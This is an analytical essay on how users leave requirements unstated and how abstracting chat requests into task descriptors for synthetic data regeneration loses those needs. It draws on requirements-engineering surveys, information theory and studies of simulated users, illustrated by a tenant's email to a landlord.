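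Incorrect disambiguation is more dangerous, because the analyst settles on a wrong meaning and may not notice. One mother wanted an automatic baby swing whose movement could change, because novelty relaxed her daughter. The analyst thought she meant a change in frequency. He realised his mistake only when they were discussing the controls and she mentioned sequences of movements in different directions. In the remaining kind, correct disambiguation, the listener picks the right meaning from several. The researchers recorded no examples of it, which is unsurprising because the listener usually doesn't notice that there was a choice.

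The analyst nearly always learned something new by asking about an ambiguity, but the software engineers and the other experts had left out different things. The analyst learned of an unstated requirement in 59% of the passages with software engineers, and learned a fact about the expert's field in 61% of the passages with other experts. If users of chat assistants are like the second group, in that they know their own circumstances far better than the listener does, they will often leave out context.

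Ferrari and colleagues call these counts "merely informative". The 232 passages were only those the analyst found ambiguous, so the percentages don't show how much stayed hidden in the rest of the conversation. The method can't detect an omission unrelated to anything the customer said. For example, the customer who wanted a smart lift could have spoken perfectly clearly and still not mentioned the certificate.

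A follow-up suggests that analysts overlook many of the ambiguities they hear. Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues (2017), in *Interview Review*, had 38 students pair up as analyst and customer for interviews of up to 20 minutes. Two of the researchers then listened to ten of the recordings and noted every ambiguity, whether or not the student analyst had reacted to it. Of the 82 ambiguities counted, the reviewers alone noticed 38 (46%), the analysts alone noticed 23 (28%), and both noticed 21 (26%).

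The reviewers had much more experience than the students, and many of the students hardly questioned their customers, perhaps because nobody was marking their interviews. A fairer comparison might have produced a smaller gap. The reviewers also differed from each other. One found 27 ambiguities that the analysts had missed and the other found 18. Together they found 38 different ones, so only 7 were on both lists. Nobody had yet asked the customers the reviewers' questions, so it is unknown how many of the ambiguities concealed anything useful.

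What a listener notices evidently depends a good deal on who is listening. A single model that reads every request and writes every descriptor would therefore miss the same kinds of things across the whole dataset. But a model can also serve as an extra reviewer. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads interview transcripts and infers requirements that nobody stated. On average, experts thought that 75% of these requirements could usefully automate something or save time. That makes them good suggestions, but the ratings don't show that the stakeholders had them in mind.

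### How often hidden requirements cause trouble

Role-play can show how a requirement stays hidden, but not how much this matters in real projects. The largest source on that is NaPiRE, an international survey. For *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016), representatives of 228 organisations in ten countries picked the five most critical problems from a list of 21. "Incomplete and/or hidden requirements" came first, with 109 votes (48%), ahead of poor communication between the project team and the customer, with 93 (41%). Respondents named the two about equally often as a cause of project failure, with 43 and 45 mentions.

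The survey's top answer combines incomplete and hidden requirements. *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* (Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues, 2016) explains that requirements are often incomplete because some of them are hidden. Respondents in Austria and Brazil also rated the two separately. Eleven of 13 Austrians and 46 of 67 Brazilians agreed at least partly that hidden requirements were a problem in their own projects, compared with 10 and 45 for incomplete ones.

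Even so, the 48% does not measure what customers leave unsaid. Respondents most often attributed this problem to the weak qualifications and inexperience of the people gathering the requirements, followed by time pressure. These are failures to ask or to check. The respondents worked for the companies building the software, and their customers might have described the same projects differently.

*The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (Palomares, Franch and colleagues, 2021) seems at first to contradict the survey. The researchers interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 companies in Sweden, and only one described a problem that they classed as tacit knowledge. The stakeholders on that project "took it for granted" that certain features would be developed, did not mention them, and did not get some of them. The researchers remark that none of the earlier studies they compared with theirs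 had identified tacit knowledge as a challenge, although those studies included NaPiRE.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the studies label the problem. Palomares and colleagues appear to have counted NaPiRE's 48% as a problem with the elicitation process. In their own interviews, ten practitioners said that stakeholders had trouble understanding or articulating their needs and priorities, which could include a good deal of tacit knowledge. The NaPiRE respondents also chose from a list that included hidden requirements, while the Swedish practitioners had to think of the problem themselves. Practitioners can report only the hidden requirements they eventually learned about. One in 24 is therefore probably too low, but neither study can show by how much.

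### From interviews to chat requests

A customer who commissions software may talk to an analyst for hours, and a mistake can waste months of work. The tenant types a few lines and gets a draft within seconds. If the draft is wrong, they can say so and get another. One could argue that a chat user therefore has no reason to state everything in advance, and that what people leave unsaid matters much less.

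People often find it easier to recognise a mistake than to foresee it. One of the Swedish practitioners had worked on moving an old system to a new platform, and the customer could not say exactly what should change until tests of the new version went wrong. Similarly, according to Breaux and Singhal, programmers who write instructions for language models report that they frequently have to add tacit knowledge after seeing output they didn't want. A bad answer can bring out an unstated requirement much as an analyst's question does, and in a chat it wastes very little time.

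Comparing software teams gives a rough test of whether quick feedback solves the problem. Agile teams work in short cycles and show customers early versions, while plan-driven teams try to settle the requirements first. In the NaPiRE survey, nearly the same share of agile and plan-driven organisations put incomplete or hidden requirements among their five worst problems.

| Size of organisation | Agile | Plan-driven |
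|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 50 employees) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Large (more than 250) | 17 of 39 (44%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

This evidence is weaker than it looks because respondents ranked their problems against each other, so the shares could stay the same even if agile methods had halved every problem. The Swedish interviews suggest the opposite, since 11 of the 13 practitioners who reported difficulties with stakeholders worked on waterfall projects, where the team typically gathers requirements at the start. We can't infer much from either result about cycles that last seconds instead of weeks.

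A more basic limit on quick correction is that users have to notice the fault. The tenant will probably see at once if the new draft leaves out the two unanswered emails, but may not notice that it omits the landlord's legal duty to make repairs if they have never heard of it. If the tone is wrong, the first sign may be the landlord's failure to reply, after the chat has ended. In the baby swing example, two people each believed they had understood the other. The mistake came to light only because the interview moved on to another subject, but many chats end after the first plausible answer.

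An assistant could ask questions first, as an analyst does, but it would have to think of the right ones. *ReqElicitGym* (2026), which tested language models as interviewers, reports that they drew out a moderate share of the unstated requirements about content and interaction, but that almost all of them drew out less than 1% of those about style. This suggests that people's tastes can go unmentioned through an entire interview. The style requirements concerned things like visual style, however, so the result may not apply to the tone of an email.

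The ranking of topics transfers poorly to chat requests. Half of the readily volunteered topics concern companies, and a tenant has no departments or IT strategy to describe. Chat users also may not volunteer their reasons as the stakeholders did. The purpose of a project comes up naturally in an interview about it, but a chat request is more like a question at a library desk, and Taylor's librarians had to ask people why they wanted the information. The trust ratings are also hard to apply, since people may be more or less guarded with a company's chatbot than with an engineer in their own office.

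The reasons for silence that do not depend on an interview are more likely to apply in chat too. A tenant can rely on a default without noticing it, skip a familiar step or overestimate what the reader knows, whether the reader is a person or a program. Chat may make this overestimation worse, because a human analyst who is lost can look puzzled, but an assistant that answers fluently gives no such warning. This is a plausible inference from the interviews, but none of these studies measured it in chat.

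Quick correction also moves the missing information into later messages. Suppose the tenant replies that the first draft sounds too friendly and that being nice has not worked. The tenant has now stated the constraint, but only in the second message. A tool that summarises whole conversations, as Clio does, could record it, but a developer who has a model write descriptors from opening messages alone will miss it.

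## What a task descriptor drops

A tenant with a broken boiler, a manager announcing redundancies and a student apologising to a tutor could all send requests that a model reduces to "editing: shorten an email". Abstraction maps many different requests to the same descriptor, so a generator that receives only the descriptor can't recover the original request and has to make up the missing details.

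Task descriptors are partly meant to merge requests, since merging protects privacy and lets a developer count tasks. Whether this does harm depends on which requests are merged. Two tenants whose messages differ only in the landlord's surname lose nothing by sharing a descriptor. But a tenant who hopes to stay on good terms with the landlord needs a different email from one who is preparing a legal claim, and a shared descriptor omits that difference.

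### Stated details and missing cues

A task descriptor can lose part of a user's need in two ways. It can omit a detail the user stated, such as the landlord's failure to answer two emails. It can also omit a cue that would have let a reader infer something the user never stated. Without the remark about the lease, for example, a reader has no reason to suspect that the tenant wants a polite email.

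A checker can find omitted details by comparing the descriptor with the request. Missing cues are harder to spot, because the checker has to know something about the user's need to recognize that a remark pointed to it. Someone who took the mention of the lease for small talk would approve a summary that left it out. The same words can be both a detail and a cue. For example, the two unanswered emails are a fact that the new draft may have to mention, and they also suggest that another gentle reminder won't work.

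A descriptor can instead record the conclusion and drop the cue, as in "shorten an email, keeping it friendly". This works if the model that wrote the descriptor drew the right conclusion. If the tenant is ready to move out, the descriptor contains a wrong requirement, and a later reader can't see the remark that might have made them doubt it.

Both losses occur with real requests. Tamkin and colleagues printed six conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, next to the summaries and cluster titles that Clio produced for them. The table paraphrases four of the six.

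| What the user sent | Clio's summary | Narrowest cluster title |
|---|---|---|
| A quiz question about the American colonists' grievances, ending "(1 Point)" | Answer multiple-choice questions about the colonies and England | Answer or create multiple-choice questions on history and politics |
| Why should my crew in a Roblox game play ranked matches when the top crews are online? Please avoid "generic stuff" like skill improvement | Give reasons to play top crews, beyond generic skill improvement | Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings |
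| Write a caption for a video on why local small businesses should use video marketing | Write a caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses | Create social media captions for diverse topics |
| How do I deal with GPU use when I call "trainer.train" to fine-tune a language model? | Explain how to reduce GPU use in fine-tuning | Give technical guidance on developing language models |

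The summary drops the "(1 Point)", a cue that the user was probably taking a graded test, which bears on whether an explanation would help more than a bare answer. The cluster title then covers both answering quiz questions and writing them, so a pupil and a teacher could share a descriptor. In the gaming example, the summary keeps what the user wanted to avoid, but the cluster title drops it. The user also wanted to compare times when the top crews are online with times when they aren't, and the summary changes this question slightly.

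In the remaining two rows, a general term replaced a specific one. "Video marketing" became "digital marketing", although the subject of the clip was video. The other replaced term, the programmer's "trainer.train", is the name of the function that caused the trouble and would help an expert guess which software library the instructions should cover.

These losses come from summarising itself rather than from Clio's privacy instructions, because none of the missing details would identify anyone. Tamkin and colleagues chose the six conversations to show how the tool works, so the sample doesn't indicate how often such losses occur. Most of the losses are harmless for counting topics.

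### Kinds of detail at risk

A short label tends to omit at least seven kinds of detail from the tenant's case. Some are in the message, and a reader could only suspect the others.

| Kind of detail | In the tenant's case | How it could change the response |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Getting the boiler mended | The email should ask for a repair by a certain date |
| Audience | A landlord who decides on the lease | Tone, and how much background he needs |
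| Stakes | No heating, and perhaps the home itself | How carefully to check any claim about the landlord's duties |
| Earlier attempts | Two emails without a reply | A third mild reminder is a poor choice |
| Things to avoid | Perhaps anything that sounds like a threat | Leave out talk of withholding rent |
| Priorities among constraints | Brevity against a full record of dates | Which sentences to cut first |
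| The user's own uncertainty | Perhaps whether to renew at all | Offer two versions, or ask |

Purpose affects most of the other rows. If the tenant only wants a shorter draft, two friendly lines are enough. But if the email has to get a repair done, the assistant must work out what would make this particular landlord act, so the audience, the stakes and the earlier attempts all matter.

Even a long descriptor can easily lose the user's priorities. Suppose a tenant asks a model to shorten an email to a landlord, and the model describes the task as "shorten an email; keep it polite; keep the important facts". The tenant might agree with every item, but the list doesn't show which matters most when they conflict. For example, the model should probably cut the dates of earlier unanswered emails if the landlord reads messages on his phone between jobs, but should certainly keep them if the tenant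 may one day show the email to a court.

Summaries also tend to make a hesitant message look definite. If the tenant had added "or should I just ring him?", they would have been asking whether to send an email at all. The descriptor "shorten an email" would omit that question and imply that the tenant had already decided to email. A good response to the full message might have pointed out that a phone call gets a quicker reply but leaves no record.

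Some of these details may be missing from the request itself. Business stakeholders, for example, rarely volunteer how they will measure success. When the details are present, the descriptor can keep them only if its format has a place for them. CodecLM's format, a use case and skills, has no place for any of the seven, though the use case may hint at the purpose.

*From Real to Synthetic* (2025) uses a format that can keep more detail. It divides a request into the ability needed to answer it, the area of knowledge, the expected type of output and "extra information", which ties the request to a real situation. The last field could hold the lease and the two emails. But the prompt's examples of extra information are numbers, codes and quotations, so a model that follows them may copy the date of a message and miss the reason it matters. The extra information also doesn't have to come from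 a user. To write a new request, the model reads a document, imagines someone who might ask an assistant about it, and fills in the four fields for that person.

### How much information can survive

Information theory limits how much a regenerated request can reveal about the original user's need. *CS5275 Lecture 8* (Scarlett, 2025) defines the quantities involved, starting with surprise. Learning that an event with probability p has happened provides log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a fair coin landing heads provides 1 bit, and an event that was certain to happen provides none.

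Let N be the need behind a request that someone picks at random. Its entropy is the average surprise over all the possible needs n:

H(N) = Σ P(n) log₂(1/P(n)).

This measures how uncertain a reader is about the need before seeing anything. H(N | R) is the average uncertainty that remains after the reader sees the request R. The difference is the mutual information, or the amount that the request reveals about the need:

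I(N; R) = H(N) − H(N | R).

Now let D be the descriptor and R′ the regenerated request. The four items form a chain:

N → R → D → R′.

The arrows mean that each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. The model that writes the descriptor sees the request but can't read the tenant's mind, and the generator sees the descriptor but not the request. For any such chain, the data processing inequality gives

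I(N; R′) ≤ I(N; D) ≤ I(N; R).

The proof is short. There are two ways to split up what D and R′ together reveal about the need:

I(N; D, R′) = I(N; D) + I(N; R′ | D) = I(N; R′) + I(N; D | R′).

The generator works from D alone, so R′ adds no information about the need once D is known, and I(N; R′ | D) is zero. This leaves I(N; R′) = I(N; D) − I(N; D | R′). The subtracted term can't be negative, so the regenerated request never carries more information about the need than the descriptor does. The same steps prove the other half of the inequality. Random choices by the generator don't change this, because a 100-word limit picked at random has no connection with what the tenant needed.

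Suppose, for example, that four equally common needs lie behind requests to shorten an email: getting the recipient to act without offending them, leaving a record for a dispute, fitting a length limit, and helping someone who reads with difficulty. The entropy of the need is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Suppose also that, for each need, three quarters of requests make it clear and the rest give no hint of it. A reader is then left with 2 bits of uncertainty a quarter of the time, or 0.5 bits on average, so requests carry an average of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits about the need.

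The category "editing: shorten an email" is the same for all four needs, so it carries 0 bits of information about the need. A developer could add a field for the purpose. If the model fills it in correctly for 60% of requests and leaves it blank for the rest, regardless of the need, the remaining uncertainty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 bits and the descriptor carries 1.2 bits. The last row of the table assumes that the generator makes the purpose clear in half of the requests it writes from a filled field and gives no hint of it in the rest.

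| Text | Share that makes the need plain | Information about the need | Success rate of the best possible guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 75% | 1.5 bits | 81% |
| Bare category | 0% | 0 bits | 25% |
| Category with purpose field | 60% | 1.2 bits | 70% |
| Regenerated request, purpose used half the time | 30% | 0.6 bits | 48% |

The 1.2-bit figure depends on the blanks being unrelated to the need. If the model filled in the field for only 15% of people in a dispute but 75% of people with each of the other three needs, the overall share would still be 60%. A blank would then suggest a dispute, and the descriptor would carry about 1.3 bits.

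Remaining uncertainty also sets a minimum error rate. This result is called Fano's inequality, and Xie's *Lecture 4* derives it alongside the data processing inequality. With only the category, the minimum is 75%, the same as for blind guessing, and a more capable generator can't lower it.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) found that a model given a simple prompt to write a request from a task description tended to merely rephrase the description. The researchers therefore had GPT-5-mini play a worker sharing a prompt that had saved time on the task. They first asked for a prompt that saved 90–100% of the time, then lowered the figure until a stronger model, GPT-5.2, accepted the result as answerable and typical of the occupation. This produces fuller requests, but the added detail comes from a model playing a worker, so it can't reveal more about a particular person's need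 than the description did.

### When something else enters the chain

The limit applies only if no information about the need reaches the new request by another route. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, examine this condition to explain why training on synthetic data sometimes works very well and sometimes makes models worse. They call a process closed if it recycles a model's own output, and open if an outside signal S, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a fixed teacher model, adds relevant information. Applied to the need, the upper limit becomes

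I(N; R′) ≤ I(N; D) + I(N; S | D).

The second term is what the signal reveals about the need beyond what the descriptor reveals. This term could be positive for Google's keyword method, because the method's generator trains on the private texts themselves.

Most outside signals used in training don't measure whether an answer meets the user's need. Li and colleagues mainly study whether a model learns what makes an answer correct, and a test suite is an excellent signal for that. It can show that a program runs, but not whether the program was what the original user needed. A pipeline can therefore get outside information about correctness but none about the need. CodecLM's filter appears to be like this. It may well improve the answers, but the model that scores them has no access to the person whose request supplied the descriptor.

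In ongoing work, Li and colleagues trained a judge model to infer unstated criteria from a conversation and check whether responses met them, with no outside standard for the criteria. After each round they retrained the judge on its own output. It accepted fewer responses every time and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the responses had not changed. Its criticisms looked reasonable in any single round. The researchers report no figures, and the comparison with abstraction is loose because abstraction usually happens once, not in a loop. But the result suggests that guesses about unstated criteria can go badly wrong when nobody who holds the criteria checks them.

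### Limits of the inequality

Losing information does not necessarily mean losing anything useful. Scarlett introduces the measure as one that quantifies information "without any regard to significance or importance". If a short, courteous email with the dates of the earlier messages would serve all four needs equally well, the bare category would still lose all the information about the need, but no sender would be worse off. Conversely, if one sender in a hundred is at risk of eviction, knowing whether a given sender is at risk provides only 0.08 bits of information on average, but it could matter more than everything else in the message.

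The inequality also concerns the link between one person's need and one new request, whereas training uses thousands of requests. Suppose the four needs are equally common, and a generator that receives only the bare category picks one with equal probability each time and writes a request that makes it plain. The requests carry 0 bits about any original sender, but the training set contains the right mix of needs, and a model could learn from it to tell them apart. The case against bare descriptors therefore also requires evidence that generators produce the wrong mix of needs, or don't write as people with those needs would.

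A longer descriptor need not lose anything relevant either. Xie remarks that data processing "may (or may not) lose information", and gives the example of tossing a bent coin repeatedly. To estimate how often it lands heads, we need only the number of tosses and the number of heads, not the order of the results. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient, and it makes the inequality an equality. A descriptor that kept everything in the tenant's message that bears on the need, and dropped the rest, would be sufficient in the same sense.

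In the coin example, a proof shows which details can be dropped, but the designer of a descriptor has no such proof because the relevant details differ from one request to the next. Copying the whole request would preserve every detail, but it would defeat the aim of protecting privacy.

The standard theory also assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. In principle, these contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, but an analyst can use it only after someone decrypts them. Processing can therefore create usable information. Likewise, a clear statement of the tenant's purpose could be more useful to a small model than three rambling paragraphs that imply it.

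Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) develop the point for training data in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They note that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength using only the rules and its own games, although classical theory seems to imply that it learned almost nothing. They also trained language models to predict the result of applying simple rules 48 times to a row of 64 cells. One rule produced repetitive patterns that the model learned quickly. Another produced output that the model could not predict, which left it no structure to learn. A third produced complicated but partly predictable patterns, and the model kept learning from these for longer. Generating the data took the same amount of computing in each case, so the usefulness of generated data depends heavily on the process behind it.

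These results suggest that regenerated requests aren't necessarily poor training material just because they add no information in the classical sense. But the results don't help recover an individual's need. If a descriptor is identical for all four needs, no amount of computing will reveal which one the tenant had. Finzi and colleagues also point out that their measure of learnable structure doesn't show whether the structure is relevant to a particular task.

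### An older dispute about categories

Software designers had a similar argument in the 1990s. The computer scientist Terry Winograd and his colleague Fernando Flores had designed The Coordinator, an office message system based on speech act theory, which treats speaking as a form of action. Users chose each message's type, such as a request or promise, from a short list, then wrote the content in ordinary words and entered how the message related in time to others. The system could then track commitments and warn people when one was in trouble. Winograd and Flores did not expect a computer to recognise these types from the text, so they had users label their own intentions.

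In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, objected that such a scheme imposes discipline on the people who use it. She drew on studies of recorded conversation in which a speaker's intention takes shape through the listener's responses. If so, a label that the sender picks in advance fixes the intention before the listener has helped shape it. She also argued that "requesting" may be a simple category even though the act itself is not simple, and compared the system to a method that trains painters to use only primary colours. She wrote that once a conversation is in the system, people can no longer describe it in other terms.

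Suchman's larger concern was power. She borrowed an example from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who had studied teenagers with modified cars. Adults called them "teenagers", but they called themselves "hotrodders" and decided among themselves who counted as one. In her view, outsiders can control people by imposing categories on them, and refusing those categories is a form of resistance. She cited reports that The Coordinator's users adopted some of its features and ignored others.

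Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied that she had mistaken a tool for a theory of everything people do. He gave the example of his grandfather, who ran a small shop out of his pocket until the business grew and the tax office required more than his memory of the year's transactions. A company with 10,000 employees around the world can't function if everyone keeps accounts in their own way. Winograd argued that categories for commitments similarly let people work together when they can't sort out misunderstandings face to face. These categories don't prevent anyone from seeing the same events differently, just as a notation for dance steps doesn't prevent other ways of studying dance.

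He also conceded that explicit categories suit some settings better than others, and that they had worked better for managing engineering changes in a factory than among researchers in a laboratory. He accepted that people who live with a situation have to take part in designing the categories for it, and warned that it is dangerous to expect a formal description to hold everything that matters to the people involved.

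In *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) answered Winograd and twelve other commentators. She said that the issue was who produces general categories, for whom and in whose interest, and denied that she opposed such categories as such. In her reading, the Coordinator's categories reflected managers' concerns, but its designers presented them as universal. She did not accept effectiveness as a neutral test, because someone has to decide what counts as effective. She acknowledged that she based her critique on the designers' writings, not on a study of people using the system, so the exchange offers more argument than evidence.

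Winograd's defence works well for counting requests, because a developer who wants to know whether demand for editing is growing needs fixed categories. It works less well for regeneration. In The Coordinator, the recipient read both the label and the message, and a bookkeeper who writes "repairs" in a ledger can go back to the receipt. The generator gets only the label, so it has no access to whatever the label leaves out.

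Suchman's concern about control applies less easily here, since nobody makes the tenant use the word "editing" or reprimands them for choosing the wrong label, but her question about whose interests the categories serve still applies. The use cases and skills that Wang and colleagues chose are convenient for a developer who has to organise every kind of request. An advice service for tenants would more likely sort the same messages by whether the heating works, whether the landlord replies and when the lease ends.

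Users of The Coordinator could also pick a different label or ignore the feature, whereas the tenant never sees the descriptor. None of the pipelines described earlier meets Winograd's own condition that the people concerned should take part. A developer could partly meet it by showing a few users the labels for their requests and asking what is missing, and the tenant would probably mention the boiler.

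## What regeneration puts in place of the lost detail

A generator that receives only "editing: shorten an email" has to make up who the email is for, what it is about and why it needs cutting. It fills these gaps with whatever its training made likely. It might write, "Can you tighten this email to my project sponsor? She reads everything on her phone, and the budget meeting is on Thursday."

This request is about as detailed as the tenant's, but the sponsor and the meeting are invented, so the details don't reflect anybody's need. They still work as cues, since the phone suggests that the email should be very short and the meeting suggests a deadline. CodecLM also invents details when it adds complications to make requests harder. A developer who judged regenerated requests by their level of detail would not notice that real users' needs are missing.

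A model's habits are easiest to see when a prompt leaves almost everything open. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 604 of the 750 responses (81%). They were testing the claim in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests, and they reject much of the evidence for it. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and the earlier paper had no human answers for comparison, so people might also choose rivers. They also got more varied responses just by changing the prompt. A developer can therefore move a generator away from its usual details, but prompting for variety doesn't supply the details real users would have mentioned.

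### Three standards of fidelity

Whether invented details matter depends on what the regenerated requests are supposed to match. The strictest standard requires each one to match the original request, including the landlord, the boiler and the lease. A generator working from a bare descriptor can meet this standard only by luck, and a developer who cares about privacy doesn't want it to.

Another standard is that the regenerated requests, as a group, have the same mix of tasks, lengths and tones as the real ones, even if none of them corresponds to a particular user. This standard can also require cues and needs to go together as they do among real users. For example, if tenants who mention a lease renewal usually need a gentle email, regenerated tenants who mention one should usually need one too.

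A regenerated data set can match the distribution of real requests and still get the relation between cues and needs wrong. Suppose 100 real tenants ask for help with an email to a landlord. The table compares their requests with two invented sets of regenerated ones. No one behind the regenerated requests has a need, so the "right" tone for a response is whatever its writer or grader treats as right.

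| Mentions the lease renewal | Right tone | Real requests | Regenerated, cue ignored | Regenerated, cue exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Gentle | 40 | 25 | 50 |
| Yes | Firm | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| No | Gentle | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| No | Firm | 40 | 25 | 50 |

Each set has 50 requests that mention the lease and 50 that call for a gentle tone, so a developer who counted the two features separately would see no difference between the sets. Among the real tenants, guessing the tone from the lease would be right 80 times out of 100. If the generator drops the link between lease and tone, the guess is right 50 times, no better than chance. If the generator exaggerates the link, the guess is always right, because the 20 tenants who don't fit the pattern have disappeared.

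Developers often check only whether the distribution of synthetic text matches that of real text. MAUVE, a common score for this, clusters real and synthetic texts together and compares how many of each fall in every cluster (*How to DP-fy Your Data*, 2025). In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), synthetic user instructions made without privacy protection scored above 0.98 out of 1 against real ones, while FLAN, a public collection of instructions, scored below 0.2. But a high score doesn't guarantee that synthetic text preserves the facts in the original. On one of the collections in *ContinuousBench* (2026), private synthetic text kept a relatively high MAUVE score, although models trained on it answered far fewer questions about those facts.

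The closest measurements of how cues relate to needs come from survey research in which researchers describe a person to a language model and ask it to answer a questionnaire as that person would. The description corresponds to the cues, and the answers correspond to the need. The analogy is loose because people can state a survey answer but may be unable to state a need.

A method that ignores the cues can look excellent in such a study. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) includes a baseline that draws each answer at random from the real answers to that question, ignoring the person's other answers. Of the baselines, it reproduces the distribution of answers best but the correlations between them worst.

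Language models often exaggerate the cues they are given. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the profile of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared the answers to 15 questions. The profile accounted for 0.19 of the variance in the real people's answers but, on the same scale, 0.62 in Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 0.47 in GPT-5-mini's. The models gave the answer typical of a profile much more consistently than people with that profile do, and they relied most on whichever detail was closest in meaning to the question. Their answers correlated only weakly (0.28 and 0.26) with those of the person described. A generator that did the same would write nearly every tenant who mentions a lease as wanting to stay friendly.

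Asking a model for several examples at once can add to the exaggeration. Thomas S. (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, found that generating ten survey respondents together instead of one at a time raised the error in correlations by 48–58% for one model and 114–127% for another, mostly by making the relationships too strong. CodecLM's generator also writes several requests at a time, but nobody has checked whether this has the same effect on requests.

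Models can also state a detail and then ignore it in what they write. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) assigned simulated people a personality and a level of cognitive reflection, which is the tendency to question a tempting first answer. The simulated people described their assigned personalities accurately on questionnaires. But on two short tests of trick questions, all those played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks, including those meant to be unreflective. With three other models, 49% to 85% got full marks, compared with under 10% of real participants.

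A model that matches people's overall responses to cues may still fail to reproduce how those responses vary from person to person. According to *Beyond Averages* (2026), several models correctly reproduced which combinations of brand and promotion shoppers found more attractive, but lost much of the variation between shoppers.

The evidence for chat is only indirect. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model infer lasting facts about users from their conversations, then asked annotators to check the inferences. The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of them when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. The synthetic chats apparently contained clearer cues to the facts about the user. The difference may be smaller for ordinary regenerated requests, because these synthetic chats came from data sets built to test personalisation.

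### Simulated users compared with real ones

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measures the match with the overall distribution more directly, using whole conversations. It uses 5,000 WildChat conversations in which users wanted code and 5,000 in which they wanted a piece of writing. An earlier study, *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), had already used GPT-4o to reduce each conversation to a task descriptor in the form of a user goal. GPT-4o was instructed to summarise the intent while "abstracting away specific details".

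Mehri and colleagues gave each goal to a user simulator, a language model that plays the user's side of a conversation, and had it talk to an assistant. They reminded the simulator in its prompt that people make typos, dislike typing and don't reveal everything at the start. They tested 24 simulators, 22 of them general-purpose models and two with extra training in imitating users.

Another model then described the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation under six facets:

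- how the user makes requests, including how much they leave unspecified
- how they respond to the assistant
- what context they provide, and when
- their communication style
- the function of each message, under two different classification schemes

The researchers converted the descriptions into embeddings and sorted these into 500 clusters. Let P(c) be the share of real conversations in cluster c, Q(c) the share of simulated ones, and M(c) the average of the two. The main score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

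JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) log(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log(Q(c)/M(c)).

The score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 if they don't overlap at all. To find out how low a score to reasonably expect, the researchers also compared the real conversations with those of other real users who had similar goals.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
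| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| humanlm-opinion (trained to imitate users) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b (trained to imitate users) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B (the lowest-ranked) | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Even the best simulators are far from the real users, and all of them do worse on writing. UserLM-8b scores best on writing, but Naous and colleagues trained it on WildChat, so its training data may include some of the test conversations.

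For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, the simulator reproduced users who ask for alternatives, reject a proposed solution or point out errors. It missed users who write tersely and issue commands, and it added far more greetings, enthusiasm and thanks than real users showed. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports a similar contrast, with people averaging 9.2 words per turn and a standard simulator averaging 54.6. More realistic personas brought the simulator's average down to 11.4 words and raised its average overlap with human behaviour across 19 features from 56% to 79%.

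Terseness can be a cue to what a user wants, as well as a matter of style. A user who types only "still broken" probably wants a fix more than an explanation. A polite paragraph about the same error wouldn't suggest that preference.

Simulators do better when facets are scored separately. The table compares the best score any of the 24 achieved with the score for other real users.

| Facet | Coding: real users | Coding: best simulator | Writing: real users | Writing: best simulator |
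|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.029 | 0.294 |
| Context | 0.029 | 0.202 | 0.023 | 0.235 |
| Responses | 0.032 | 0.279 | 0.030 | 0.449 |
| Communication style | 0.028 | 0.356 | 0.023 | 0.424 |
| Function of messages (DAMSL scheme) | 0.026 | 0.370 | 0.025 | 0.432 |
| Function of messages (SGD scheme) | 0.321 | 0.505 | 0.331 | 0.454 |

Simulators are best at reproducing how much people specify and what sort of background they give. These facets, requests and context, have the lowest scores on both tasks and are the most relevant to a user's need. This is evidence that regeneration doesn't necessarily produce requests with an unrealistic amount of context, although half of the simulators scored above 0.36 on context for coding.

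However, the favourable result applies only to the distribution. The prompts for describing behaviour forbid any mention of the topic, so a description can record that a user gave background but not whether it mattered. The invented project sponsor could count as the same kind of context as the tenant's landlord. A simulator could score perfectly on this facet with details that don't affect what a good response would be.

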